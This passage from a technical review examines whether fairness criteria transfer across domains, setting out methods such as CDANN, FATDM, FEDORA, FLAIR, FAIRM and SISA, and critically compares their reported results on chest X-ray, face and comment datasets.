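Demographic parity generally doesn't carry over. When prevalence rises by Δ_a in group a, the group's rate of positive predictions rises by (TPR_a − FPR_a) · Δ_a. The signed gap between two groups therefore stays the same only if

(TPR_0 − FPR_0) · Δ_0 = (TPR_1 − FPR_1) · Δ_1

For Haupt and colleagues' pneumonia detector, TPR − FPR is 0.60 for men and 0.508 for women. If prevalence falls by 10 percentage points among men, it must fall by 11.8 points among women to leave the signed gap unchanged.

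Predictive parity, which requires that a positive prediction be correct equally often in every group, also depends on prevalence. When half of each sex has pneumonia, 78.8% of the men and 73.3% of the women whom the detector flags have the disease. If the prevalence among women falls to 20% and P(X|Y,A) doesn't change, the figure for women drops to 40.7%, even though the error rates in both groups stay the same.

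The table gives a condition that is sufficient for each gap to transfer.

| Criterion | What should be the same across domains | Effect of a change in prevalence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Distribution of Z among the positives in each group | None |
| Equalized odds | Distribution of Z in each cell of label and group | None |
| Demographic parity | Distribution of Z in each group | Gap generally changes |
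| Predictive parity | Joint distribution of Z and the label in each group | Gap generally changes |

Asiaee and Aryan checked these predictions on synthetic data with two groups. The source prevalences were 30% in the first group and 50% in the second, and the target prevalences ranged from 10% and 70%, respectively, to 70% and 10%. The summed equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled census income data to change the proportion of high earners in each sex. The demographic parity gap was 0.149 when the proportions were 20% and 25%, and 0.216 when they were 8% and 45%. Both tests held P(X|Y,A) fixed by design, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real shifts have this form. For example, when a hospital receives more advanced cases, the features of its sick patients change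 as well as their number.

Restoring demographic parity can also worsen equalized odds. When Asiaee and Aryan reset the thresholds for one synthetic target, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15 and accuracy fell by nearly 2 points.

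## How the stronger condition is imposed in training

CDANN's adversarial design extends directly to invariance given label and group, using the scheme from Pham and colleagues with one domain discriminator for each label and another for each pair of label and group. With |Y| labels and |A| groups, the number of discriminators is

|Y| + |Y| · |A| = |Y| · (1 + |A|)

Two labels and two groups require six discriminators, and five labels and four groups require 25. If every discriminator is optimal, the penalty is smallest when P(Z|Y) and P(Z|Y,A) are both the same in every source domain.

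Pham and colleagues warn that training can be unstable when there are many discriminators, and small cells are one likely reason. Suppose 5% of patients at each of three hospitals have the disease, and 10% of both sick and healthy patients belong to the smaller group. A batch with 32 images from each hospital then contains no sick patient from that group 62% of the time, and only 6% of batches contain such patients from more than one hospital. The discriminator for this cell can therefore rarely compare hospitals directly, while g changes with every batch.

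Replacing all the discriminators with one that receives only Z would bring back DANN's condition. Pham and colleagues object that a single discriminator would reduce the information in Z about the label and group, which may hurt accuracy. Giving the discriminator the label and group as well as Z, as in the single-discriminator form of CDANN, avoids this problem, but the small cells still have few examples.

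### FATDM: translating images between domains

Pham and colleagues' own method, FATDM (Fairness and Accuracy Transfer by Density Matching), has no discriminator on Z. Suppose a function m turns the X-rays of sick women in domain i into images distributed like the X-rays of sick women in domain j. If g gives each X-ray x the same distribution of Z as its counterpart m(x), then for that cell

P_i(Z|y,a) = ∫ P(Z|x) · P_i(x|y,a) dx = ∫ P(Z|m(x)) · P_i(x|y,a) dx = P_j(Z|y,a)

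The last step holds because m(x) has domain j's distribution. FATDM therefore learns the functions m first and the representation afterwards.

In the first stage, a developer trains two image-translation models, usually of a type called StarGAN. Each has a generator that takes an image, its domain and a desired domain, and produces a new image. Three losses guide the generator:

- An adversarial loss penalizes images that a discriminator can distinguish from real ones.
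- A classification loss penalizes images that the discriminator doesn't assign to the desired domain.
- A reconstruction loss penalizes differences between the original image and the result of translating it to the new domain and back.

One model, G_Y, trains on batches of images that share a label, and the other, G_YA, on batches that share both label and group. Pham and colleagues also tried CycleGAN, another translation model, in place of StarGAN.

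The second stage trains g and the classifier h. Take the X-ray X of a 50-year-old woman with an enlarged heart, where the domains are age bands. G_Y produces a version X′ for one randomly chosen age band, and G_YA produces a version X″ for another. The network g computes a vector μ for each of the three images, and the invariance loss is the average over training images of

L_inv = MSE(μ(X), μ(X′)) + MSE(μ(X), μ(X″))

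where MSE is the mean squared difference. The full objective is L_cls + ω · L_fair + γ · L_inv, with γ set to 0.1 after tuning. The fairness penalty is still necessary because invariance alone doesn't make the gap small.

The two translations can change an image in different ways. If women make up 40% of sick patients in one age band and 60% in another, a translation that matches sick patients overall must turn some men's X-rays into women's. The penalty on X′ then pushes g to ignore sex. G_YA matches men with men and women with women, so it doesn't have to change the sex shown in an image.

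### What Theorem 5 assumes

Theorem 5 of Pham and colleagues justifies replacing a distance between distributions with a squared difference. It assumes that invertible functions can exactly match the domains within each label and within each cell. It also assumes that Z is normally distributed around μ(x), with the same variance σ² for every feature and image.

The normal distribution makes the distance easy to control. Two such distributions with means μ(x) and μ(m(x)) have a Jensen-Shannon divergence, with natural logarithms, of at most

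‖μ(x) − μ(m(x))‖² / (8σ²)

and the divergence between the two domains within a cell is no larger than the average of this quantity over the cell. If the means are always half a standard deviation apart, the divergence is at most 0.03.

The noise also prevents g from lowering the invariance loss simply by shrinking μ. Without it, g could divide every μ by 10 while h multiplied its weights by 10, which would cut the invariance loss by a factor of 100 without changing any prediction. With fixed noise, shrinking μ makes Z less informative, so the prediction loss rises.

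The matching functions may not exist. In the earlier counterexample, all sick patients in group 0 at hospital B have a reading of 1, while 20% of such patients at hospital C have a reading of 0. If the image contains only that reading, no function can turn B's images of these patients into C's, because it would have to map identical images to different results.

A function could match the sick women at two hospitals exactly and still wrongly pair mild cases at one with severe cases at the other. Training on these pairs would make P(Z|Y,A) invariant by removing information about severity.

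Another weakness of FATDM is how it trains the translators. Neither the generator nor its discriminator receives the diagnosis or group as an input, so only the choice of batches separates the cells. Averaged over many batches, the gradient is nearly the same as for mixed batches with the same overall proportions. The training objective therefore mainly rewards a match between the pooled images of two domains, but Theorem 5 requires a match within each cell.

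In an extreme case with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a generator could turn every sick patient's X-ray into a healthy one from the other domain, and vice versa. The pooled images would match and translating back would recover the originals, so all three losses could be low. L_inv would then push g to give sick and healthy patients similar representations, which would conflict with the prediction loss. Image translators usually make smaller changes, so a complete swap is unlikely, but a translator could still erase or add a sign of disease. Giving the label and group to both networks would address this problem, since the source data already include them.

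FATDM needs two translation models, regardless of the number of labels and groups. Pham's *FATDM* code has separate scripts for the translation models and the final model, so a developer can train the translation models once and reuse them. But each point on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness requires training a new g and h, and the grid of ω values in Pham and colleagues' experiments has about 110 points.

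### Distance correlation instead of translation

Lian and colleagues enforce two conditions instead of comparing domains within each cell: Z is independent of the domain within each label, and independent of the group within each label and domain. As shown earlier, these together imply the stronger condition. Their method also has two stages.

In the first stage, one network learns to identify an image's domain and another learns to identify its group. Their internal representations, Z_D and Z_G, replace the category labels, because Lian and colleagues argue that a category label can't show how similar two members of a group are. The developer then freezes both networks. Overfitting doesn't matter, since the networks only describe the training images and the developer discards them afterwards.

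The second stage trains g and h on

(1 − λ) · L_cls + λ · dCor(Z_G, Z | Y, D) + γ · dCor(Z_D, Z | Y)

Here λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, unlike the λ in DANN. dCor is distance correlation, which measures whether patients who are far apart in one representation also tend to be far apart in another. To compute it, one makes a table of the distances between all pairs of patients for each representation, then subtracts each table's row and column averages and adds back its overall average. The correlation between the two tables is the squared distance correlation.

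In large samples, distance correlation approaches zero only if the two representations are independent, so it detects relationships that ordinary correlation misses. For example, if three patients have values −1, 0 and 1 on one feature and 1, 0 and 1 on another, the ordinary correlation is zero but the distance correlation is 0.56.

Lian and colleagues chose it over direct estimates of mutual information partly because a common neural estimator gives only a lower bound, and the true value can be large even when the lower bound is small. Another alternative, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, depends on the choice of a similarity function.

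Small batches are a problem here too. With only two patients, the standard estimate of distance correlation is exactly 1 whenever they differ in both representations, even if the representations are unrelated. The estimate improves with more patients, but it remains too high when patients are few and the representations have many dimensions. A batch of 32 images from a hospital where 5% of patients are sick gives the fairness term an average of 1.6 sick patients to compare. A developer can oversample sick patients without changing what the term measures, because it already conditions on the label.

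Making Z independent of Z_G can also remove too much. To distinguish men from women on an X-ray, the group network may encode body size or bone density, and it may encode signs of disease as well. The independence constraint then removes these from Z along with sex. Parikh and colleagues warn that removing demographic information can itself create new bias. FATDM's invariance loss within cells carries less of this risk because it lets the groups differ as long as each group looks the same in every domain.

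A single trained network covers the whole trade-off. During training, λ varies, and the network receives the value of λ along with the image. At deployment, the developer can set λ anywhere from 0 to just below 1 without retraining. Lian and colleagues evaluate 100 settings this way.

### Generating synthetic domains

*Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FEDORA, a method that generates new domains instead of translating between existing ones. Its three encoders split an image into a semantic factor (what determines the label), a sensitive factor (what reveals the group) and a style factor (what varies between domains). A decoder turns the three factors back into an image.

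For each training image, FEDORA keeps the semantic factor and draws new sensitive and style factors at random. The decoder turns these factors into a synthetic image, which keeps the original label, and a small classifier assigns it a group. The main classifier then trains on three losses: its prediction error, the difference between its predictions for the original and synthetic images, and the demographic parity gap in both sets of images. The weights on the last two losses rise whenever those losses exceed a chosen limit.

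If the three factors separate perfectly, predictions depend only on the semantic factor. Zhao, Wang and colleagues assume that the semantic factor is tied to the label and doesn't change between domains. Under these assumptions, predictions are independent of domain and group within each label, so equalized odds holds and transfers across domains.

The fairness loss can work against this result. In the synthetic images, the group is random and unrelated to the label, so demographic parity does not reduce accuracy, but in the original images group and label can be strongly related. One of the paper's datasets contains handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with background color as the sensitive attribute. Among the blue digits, the proportion of positive labels differs by 87 percentage points between the two backgrounds. A perfect classifier would have no equalized-odds gap on these digits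 but a demographic parity gap of 87 points. If the backgrounds are equally common, exact demographic parity would limit accuracy on blue digits to 56.5%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues note that their framework also allows other fairness criteria, and equalized odds would avoid the conflict.

The separation is also uncertain because none of the losses that train the encoders and decoder uses the diagnosis. These are reconstruction losses and one loss that predicts the group from the sensitive factor. If signs of disease ended up in the style factor, FEDORA would generate healthy-looking images labeled as sick and train the classifier to treat them the same as images that show disease. *FEED* (2024) uses the same three-way split within meta-learning, which simulates the move to a new domain during training.

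*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits images into only two factors, content and style. Its method, FLAIR, combines the content of one image with the style of another. Exchanging content between images with the same label, or style between images from the same domain, should leave the reconstructed image unchanged. The condition doesn't allow for differences between patients who share a diagnosis and a hospital, so it can hold only roughly on real X-rays.

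To make content fair, FLAIR sorts each group's content vectors into K clusters and replaces every vector with a weighted average of the cluster centers. The fairness loss compares how much total weight the two groups give to cluster 1, cluster 2 and so on. But each group has its own centers, and the loss doesn't compare their positions. When both groups divide evenly between two clusters, the loss is zero even if h classifies both of the men's centers as positive and both of the women's as negative. FLAIR also requires each patient's group at deployment, because the group determines which centers it uses.

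### FAIRM: stable moments across groups

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, propose a stricter relative of IRM. For every function u that the final classifier could apply to the representation Z, two averages must be the same in every training environment:

E[u(Z) · Y] and E[u(Z)²]

FAIRM chooses the representation with the lowest prediction error among those that meet both conditions. For linear models with mean-zero variables, the conditions require the covariance among the features and the covariance between the features and the outcome to be the same in every environment. Feature covariances therefore match, as in CORAL, and the best linear predictor is the same in every environment, as in IRM.

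The extra condition can exclude useful features. In the earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the cause X₁ has a stable effect on Y, so IRM should keep it. But the average of X₁² is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so X₁ fails FAIRM's condition. X₂ fails too, so no features remain.

Testing every subset of p features would mean checking 2^p combinations, so the linear algorithm removes features whose relation to the outcome varies, then builds at most one candidate set around each remaining feature. It fits a model to each set and selects the one that performs best on separate data. Li and Zhang's guarantee requires a diversity condition, under which any representation that is unstable in some environment is also noticeably unstable among the training environments. More varied training data make this condition more plausible, but a developer can't verify it for an unseen environment.

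For fairness, Li and Zhang treat groups as environments. Their criterion is multi-calibration, which here means that among people with the same predicted value, the average outcome equals that value in every group. This differs from equalized odds because even if 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% are sick in each group, the classifier can miss a larger share of sick patients in one group than in the other. FAIRM therefore doesn't impose the stronger condition, though a developer could treat each combination of hospital and group as an environment to keep calibration stable across both.

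### When hospitals protect different attributes

FATDM and the method of Lian and colleagues assume one sensitive attribute that is the same in every domain. Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes Across Domains*, consider hospitals that require fairness for different attributes, such as sex at one and both race and age at another. With n possible attributes there are 2^n combinations, and earlier methods would need a separate model for each.

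SISA is a single model with two encoders. One produces a representation for accuracy, which should match across domains for patients with the same label. The other receives the image and a code for the attributes that count as sensitive, and produces a separate block of features for each attribute. A StarGAN translates the image to another domain while keeping the label and all the attributes fixed. For each attribute, the loss pulls the original's and the translation's blocks together if their codes agree, and pushes them apart to a minimum distance if the codes disagree. A fairness penalty then compares predictions across the groups that the code defines.

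This approach saves time when there are many attributes. The paper's supplement reports that with four attributes, SISA trained in 14.5 hours, compared with 63 hours for the full set of FATDM models. With two attributes, SISA was slower on the cardiomegaly dataset (5.6 hours compared with 4.1) but faster on the dataset for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung (2.2 hours compared with 3.7).

However, the cells get smaller quickly as attributes are added. Four yes-or-no attributes and two labels make 32 cells per domain, or 96 for three domains. Even if the source hospitals have different requirements, each must still record every attribute, because SISA's translator trains on the values of all of them.

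| Method | Condition it enforces | Labels needed in training | Needed at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator per label and per cell | Z ⊥ D given Y; Z ⊥ D given Y and A | D, Y, A | Image |
| FATDM | Z ⊥ D given Y; Z ⊥ D given Y and A | D, Y, A | Image |
| Lian and colleagues | Z ⊥ D given Y; Z ⊥ A given Y and D | D, Y, A | Image and chosen λ |
| FEDORA | Same prediction after a change of style or sensitive factor; Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, A | Image |
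| FLAIR | Content ⊥ D given Y; equal cluster weights for each group | D, Y, A | Image and group |
| FAIRM | Equal moments of Z and Y in each environment | Y and environment (group, for fairness) | Input features |
| SISA | Accuracy features ⊥ D given Y; fairness features ⊥ D given Y and the attributes, where requirements agree | D, Y, all attributes | Image and list of sensitive attributes |

### Alternatives from 2026

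Two recent approaches start from the cause of the shift. In one, Asiaee and Aryan reset each group's threshold when only the prevalence within groups changes. This is much simpler than retraining, but the classifier must know each patient's group.

*CIPHER* (2026), a method for medical images, distinguishes several ways a sensitive attribute can affect a classifier: through which patients are in the data, how a disease appears in different groups, and shortcuts in the image. According to the paper, earlier methods usually change only one of these, most often by resampling groups or generating extra images. By intervening on several together, *CIPHER* reduced worst-group gaps in AUROC under distribution shift by 8.5% to 61.6% compared with existing approaches. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Two groups can have the same AUROC but different error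 rates at a shared threshold, so these results don't establish that equalized odds transfers.

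## Comparisons on datasets cut into domains

Researchers have mostly tested these methods by cutting one dataset into domains, training on all but one, and measuring accuracy and fairness on the one left out. This gives them several target domains with little effort, with labels and groups recorded the same way in each. It also lets them choose which kind of shift to test, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

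### Chest X-rays cut by age and by rotation

Pham and colleagues compared the four methods with ERM and with their own method, FATDM, which trains for invariance given label and group. All their images come from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection of 377,110 chest X-rays. For cardiomegaly, the domains are four age bands and the sensitive attribute is sex. For edema, the domains are five image rotations, from 0 to 60 degrees in steps of 15, and the sensitive attribute is age. The rotations imitate misalignment between devices.

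Every method, including ERM, trained the same type of network with a fairness penalty, ω · L_fair, added to its loss, so the comparison measures what invariance adds to a penalty on source data. Training lasted ten passes through the data, and the final network was the one from the pass that did best on a held-out tenth of the source data.

For each method, the researchers raised ω from 0 to 10 and plotted error against the fairness gap on the held-out domain. They rescaled both axes to run from 0 to 1 and measured the area under the curve. A method that combines low error with a small gap has a curve near the lower left corner, and so a small area. The table gives these areas, with error measured as 1 − AUROC and the fairness gap as the summed equalized-odds gap in average predicted probabilities.

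| Experiment | ERM | DANN | CDANN | CORAL | IRM | FATDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, age bands as domains | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Edema, rotations as domains | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.36 | no figure | 0.06 |

With age bands as domains, all four invariance methods had a worse trade-off than ERM. With rotations as domains, DANN and CDANN did better than ERM, and CORAL did slightly worse. FATDM had by far the smallest area in both experiments.

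The paper repeats the comparison with five measures of error, two measures of the gap and two fairness criteria (equalized odds and equal opportunity). This gives each method 20 scores per disease. This table shows how many of the 20 were better than ERM's.

| Experiment | DANN | CDANN | CORAL | IRM | FATDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, age bands as domains | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Edema, rotations as domains | 17 | 17 | 4 | no figure | 20 |

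The scores for one disease come from the same trained networks, so they aren't 20 independent tests. But they show that the reversal for DANN and CDANN doesn't depend on one choice of measure. IRM's results depend more on the measure. For equalized odds on cardiomegaly, IRM did better than ERM whenever the error was the misclassification rate or was based on the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and worse with the other error measures.

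Pham and colleagues write that FATDM has the smallest areas, but their tables contain two exceptions, both for equal opportunity on cardiomegaly. With the F1 error and the gap in means, ERM's area was 0.21 and FATDM's was 0.27. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, FATDM's area was slightly larger than that of GroupDRO, a baseline that minimizes the highest loss among several predefined groups.

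### A weakness of the AUROC scores

The areas rank the methods, but they don't translate into percentage points of unfairness. The two measures in the first table also have a weakness as a pair, because AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks patients, while the gap depends on the size of its probabilities. A strong fairness penalty rewards a classifier for compressing its probabilities toward 0.5. If it moves every probability nine tenths of the way, 0.9 becomes 0.54 and 0.3 becomes 0.48. The ranking and every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but a gap of 20 points in average probability shrinks to 2.

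Cross-entropy would reveal compressed probabilities, because a classifier that gives 0.54 to an obvious case has a higher loss than one that gives 0.9. On cardiomegaly, FATDM's area is 83% smaller than ERM's when the error is 1 − AUROC, but only 25% smaller when it is cross-entropy. On edema, the figures are 81% and 69%. Part of FATDM's lead on the age bands may therefore come from compressed probabilities, although the areas alone aren't enough to prove it. In every edema comparison where DANN or CDANN did worse than ERM, it also did worse when the error was cross-entropy.

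### Why the order changes

Pham and colleagues explain only the age-band result, which they attribute to the differing mix of labels and sexes mentioned earlier. The rest of this account is interpretation.

*Fairness-Aware Domain Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts* (2023) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the style of the data, from dependence shift, a change in the relationship between the sensitive attribute and the label. Rotation is a covariate shift. If the images for each angle are a random sample, the mix of diagnoses and age groups is about the same at every angle. Rotation also affects every X-ray the same way, regardless of the patient. A network that learned to undo it would have the same P(Z), P(Z|Y) and P(Z|Y,A) in every domain. The penalties of DANN and CDANN therefore favor a representation that, in this experiment, also meets the stronger condition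 on P(Z|Y,A).

There is no such easy solution when the domains are age bands. If an enlarged heart is more common at some ages than at others, matching P(Z) lowers accuracy. Label shift can't be the whole explanation, because CDANN conditions on the label and still scored 0.72. The share of women among sick patients may also differ between age bands, in which case CDANN's penalty would conflict with stability within each sex.

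CORAL doesn't fit this account well, because it also aims for marginal invariance but did no better than ERM on the rotated images. This may be because matching means and covariances is a weaker requirement than matching whole distributions. The two experiments also differ in the disease, the sensitive attribute, the number of groups and the number of source domains, and any of these might affect how the methods rank. Testing the methods on both kinds of domain with the same disease and groups would separate the explanations.

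### A pooled penalty or one for each domain

The cardiomegaly result also depends on whether the fairness penalty compares men and women in the pooled source data or within each source domain. The paper describes the purpose of L_fair as reducing the gap in each source domain. However, training draws each batch from all source domains together, so a gap computed on the whole batch would be pooled. The description doesn't make clear which version the experiments used.

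The difference matters because the pooled gap can be zero even when the gap within every domain is large, as at hospitals B and C. If the penalty was pooled, CDANN's poor score on the age bands is roughly what the theory predicts. If it was applied within each domain, the score is more surprising, because label-conditional invariance and fairness within every source domain together imply invariance given label and group. The likely explanations would then be unstable training or a target domain too different from the source domains for any invariance among them to help.

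### Variations on FATDM

Replacing StarGAN with CycleGAN as FATDM's image translator made little difference. Increasing the weight γ of the invariance penalty from zero improved performance on the target, but the best value of γ depended on the strength of the fairness penalty.

In another variation, Pham and colleagues trained g for accuracy and invariance first, froze it, and then trained a fair classifier on top. FATDM kept its advantage over DANN and CDANN on cardiomegaly when all three used this procedure. They take this as evidence that the representation itself has to satisfy the stronger condition, because a classifier that is fair on the source data can't prevent P(Z|Y,A) from changing in the target.

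These results don't show that the stronger condition caused FATDM's lead, because FATDM also learns from translated images, which DANN, CDANN, CORAL and IRM don't use. Comparing FATDM with ATDM, a version that matches only P(Z|Y), would separate the two effects. The paper includes ATDM as a baseline, and FATDM had the better trade-off, but the tables of areas omit ATDM. For the rotated X-rays, the baselines also lack an obvious and much simpler method, training ERM on randomly rotated images.

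In an edema experiment that varied the number of source domains but kept the training set the same size, FATDM and ERM both had their best trade-off with two source domains and their worst with three, with four in between. The angles ran from 0 to 30 degrees in the smallest version and from 0 to 60 in the largest, always in steps of 15. The nearest source was therefore always 15 degrees from the target, and adding domains only made the sources more different from each other. Based on Theorem 3, we would expect the trade-off to worsen steadily from two domains to four, so the result may be partly due to chance.

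### Faces and online comments

Lian and colleagues used three datasets with more labels and groups:

- **CelebA** is a collection of celebrity photos. The task is to recognize black, brown or blond hair, and the four groups combine perceived sex and age. The domains are hairstyles, with wavy and straight hair for training, receding hairlines for tuning and bangs for the test.
- **AffectNet** contains faces with seven kinds of expression. The groups are four perceived races. Training uses people aged 30 and over, and the test uses children under 10.
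- **Jigsaw** consists of online comments that are non-toxic, toxic or severely toxic. The groups depend on whether a comment mentions men, women or transgender people. The source domains are obscenity and insults, and the target is attacks on identity.

This study used DANN and CORAL without a fairness penalty and did not include CDANN or IRM. Each table cell gives the target-domain percentages for CelebA, AffectNet and Jigsaw, in that order.

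| Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap (averaged) | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8 / 62.8 / 82.4 | 14.2 / 15.0 / 17.8 | 10.5 / 10.1 / 11.1 |
| DANN | 88.6 / 66.8 / 84.2 | 15.5 / 16.5 / 17.7 | 14.4 / 12.4 / 12.1 |
| CORAL | 87.6 / 67.3 / 83.1 | 14.6 / 15.6 / 18.6 | 14.5 / 14.5 / 13.2 |
| ERM + label-conditional invariance | 89.6 / 69.8 / 87.4 | 13.5 / 15.2 / 18.8 | 11.5 / 11.1 / 11.6 |
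| ERM + fairness term | 79.4 / 59.4 / 81.4 | 13.8 / 14.8 / 15.5 | 10.4 / 8.4 / 10.9 |
| Full method (both terms) | 88.7 / 68.9 / 86.3 | 8.2 / 8.4 / 9.7 | 3.1 / 4.3 / 3.7 |
| FATDM | 85.4 / 65.6 / 85.7 | 10.9 / 9.8 / 12.3 | 6.7 / 6.3 / 5.7 |

On all three datasets, DANN and CORAL were more accurate than ERM but less fair by equal opportunity. On CelebA, DANN raised accuracy from 82.8% to 88.6%, while the equal-opportunity gap grew from 10.5 to 14.4 points. The equalized-odds gap changed less, by −0.1 to +1.5 points across the two methods. The figures are averages over three runs, with a typical spread of about one point, so the 3.9-point increase in the equal-opportunity gap on CelebA is probably real, while DANN's 1.0-point increase on Jigsaw may be chance.

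The accuracy gains are larger than those in DomainBed, where DANN was usually less accurate than ERM. The results don't contradict each other, since the datasets, networks and tuning all differ, but ERM may be a weaker baseline here.

### Neither term works well alone

In the ablations, the label-conditional term, which enforces CDANN's condition through distance correlation, gave the highest accuracy in the paper on every dataset when used alone. It did little for fairness, since the equal-opportunity gap grew by 0.5 to 1.0 points and the equalized-odds gap changed by −0.7, +0.2 and +1.0.

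On its own, the fairness term was also weak. It reduced the equalized-odds gap in the target domain by 0.4 points on CelebA, 0.2 on AffectNet and 2.3 on Jigsaw, while accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.4 points.

Together, the two terms reduced the equalized-odds gap by 6.0, 6.6 and 8.1 points, several times the sum of their separate effects. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the label-conditional version. The combined effect is consistent with the information inequality in the same paper, which requires both conditions to keep predictions stable within each cell.

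The way results are selected favors methods with an adjustable trade-off. The full method has 100 settings of λ, and the paper reports the one whose accuracy and gap come closest to the ideal point. The procedure appears to use results on the target for this choice, a kind of selection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject. ERM, DANN, CORAL and the label-conditional version have no λ to adjust, so their comparison with the full method is somewhat unequal. But the version with only the fairness term had the same advantage and still barely reduced the gap on CelebA and AffectNet, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

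A second score doesn't require choosing a single setting for each method. It measures how much of the space of possible accuracies and gaps is worse than at least one of a method's settings, so higher is better. On CelebA with equalized odds, the full method scored 75.4, FATDM 70.0, and ERM with the fairness term 56.9.

### What the other ablations add

Lian and colleagues also replaced distance correlation with two other measures of dependence. The Hilbert-Schmidt criterion gave similar results, with 86.8% accuracy and an equalized-odds gap of 8.4 points on CelebA. A neural estimate of mutual information did much worse, with 78.9% accuracy and a gap of 13.8 points, close to ERM's. Other measures can therefore provide the same benefit, but only if they detect the dependence reliably.

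Replacing the learned representations Z_D and Z_G with plain category labels for domain and group raised the equalized-odds gap on CelebA from 8.2 to 11.8 points. The version with plain labels still had a smaller gap than ERM, DANN or CORAL on every dataset.

Dividing the AffectNet training ages into two, three or five bands gave equalized-odds gaps of 8.8, 8.4 and 8.1 points, so more source domains seemed to help slightly, but the differences are within the spread between runs. Adding bands also only divided the same range of ages more finely, whereas adding rotations in the rotation experiment widened the range.

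With people aged 70 and over as the target domain on AffectNet, the full method again had the smallest gap, at 6.0 points, compared with 7.5 for FATDM and 8.5 for FEDORA. There are no figures for ERM, DANN or CORAL on this split.

FATDM's results also matter because they come from researchers who didn't design it. Compared with ERM, it reduced the equalized-odds gap by 23% on CelebA, 35% on AffectNet and 31% on Jigsaw, while accuracy rose by about 3 points on each. This supports the claim that the stronger condition helps, although gaps of 10 to 12 points remained. The Jigsaw figure deserves less weight because the paper doesn't explain how FATDM, which translates images, was adapted to text.

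### DANN with access to target images

An and colleagues tested DANN on an easier task, domain adaptation, in which it can match the source to unlabeled images from the target. They trained gender classifiers on one collection of face photos, UTKFace, and tested them on another, FairFace, with race as the sensitive attribute. They combined DANN with Laftr and CFair, two methods for training fair classifiers. The gaps are averaged equalized-odds gaps in percentage points.

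| Method | Source gap | Target gap | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.8 | 9.9 | 74.5% |
| Laftr | 2.4 | 9.8 | 74.4% |
| Laftr + DANN | 2.7 | 8.3 | 74.3% |
| CFair | 4.8 | 7.3 | 73.5% |
| CFair + DANN | 4.4 | 5.3 | 74.6% |

Laftr halved the gap on the source but left the target gap almost unchanged, so the gain in fairness didn't transfer. Adding DANN reduced the target gap by 1.5 points with Laftr and by 2.0 with CFair. Both are improvements, unlike DANN's changes in the study by Lian and colleagues, but the reported uncertainty on each figure is about 2 points. DANN also had little effect on accuracy. The researchers judged both effects limited and reached a similar conclusion about maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another method for matching distributions.

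The same researchers also ran a test with computer-generated objects, which let them control the shift exactly. The task was to recognize an object's shape, with color as the sensitive attribute and size as the factor that changed between domains. When small and large objects appeared in both domains in different proportions, Laftr alone stayed accurate and fair in the target. When the source had only small objects and the target only large ones, Laftr failed, and adding DANN didn't help. This fits the theory, in which transfer is easiest when the target is a mixture of conditions already present in the source.

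The paper's new method trains the classifier to give the same prediction for an image and an altered copy, and balances this consistency across combinations of label and group. On FairFace with Laftr, it reached 85.5% accuracy and a target gap of 5.7 points. FixMatch, a similar method without the balancing, also raised accuracy, to 83.9%, but its gap was 9.3 points. Consistency without balancing therefore transferred accuracy but not fairness, much as label-conditional invariance did on CelebA. With CFair, however, DANN's gap was 5.3 points and the new method's was 5.4, so the new method's advantage there was in accuracy.

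### Little evidence on IRM

IRM has the least evidence on fairness. The cardiomegaly experiment is the only one above that includes it. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 100,000 faces in four styles (photos, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested IRM on it, but its main results for IRM cover only accuracy and F1. On unseen styles, IRM recognized gender with 77.6% accuracy and ERM with 79.0%. For age, IRM reached 88.4% and ERM 88.0%.

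Their fairness results cover six other methods. The closest to IRM is EIIL, which infers environments from the data and then looks for a classifier that is invariant across them. With age as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute, the equalized-odds gaps were 15.2 points for both EIIL and FATDM, 14.8 for FLAIR and 13.2 for FEDORA (the main text doesn't specify whether these are sums or averages). FATDM's large advantage in its original experiments didn't reappear here. The table has no ERM figure, so we can't tell from it whether any of these methods reduced the gap.

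*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites the one favorable report, earlier experiments on internet comments in which IRM had fairness advantages over ERM. Those experiments concerned a misleading correlation between toxicity and mentions of particular demographic groups. IRM was designed to ignore unstable correlations of this kind, such as the one between color and label in Colored MNIST, so the result may not extend to a new scanner or an older patient population.

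### No common protocol

The three main studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| Study | Domains | Target data in training | Fairness training combined with DANN | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Age bands; rotations | None | Yes | Summed; predicted probabilities |
| Lian and colleagues | Hairstyles; age bands; types of comment | None | No | Averaged; predicted labels |
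| An and colleagues | Two face collections; object sizes | Unlabeled images | Yes | Averaged; predicted labels |

The fairness penalty is the most important difference. An experiment without one shows whether invariance alone makes a classifier fairer on a new domain, while an experiment with one shows whether invariance helps preserve fairness that training has already produced. DANN could fail at the first and succeed at the second, and no study here reports both for the same data. Li and colleagues compare FLAIR with all four invariance methods and FATDM, but they class the four as methods that don't consider fairness.

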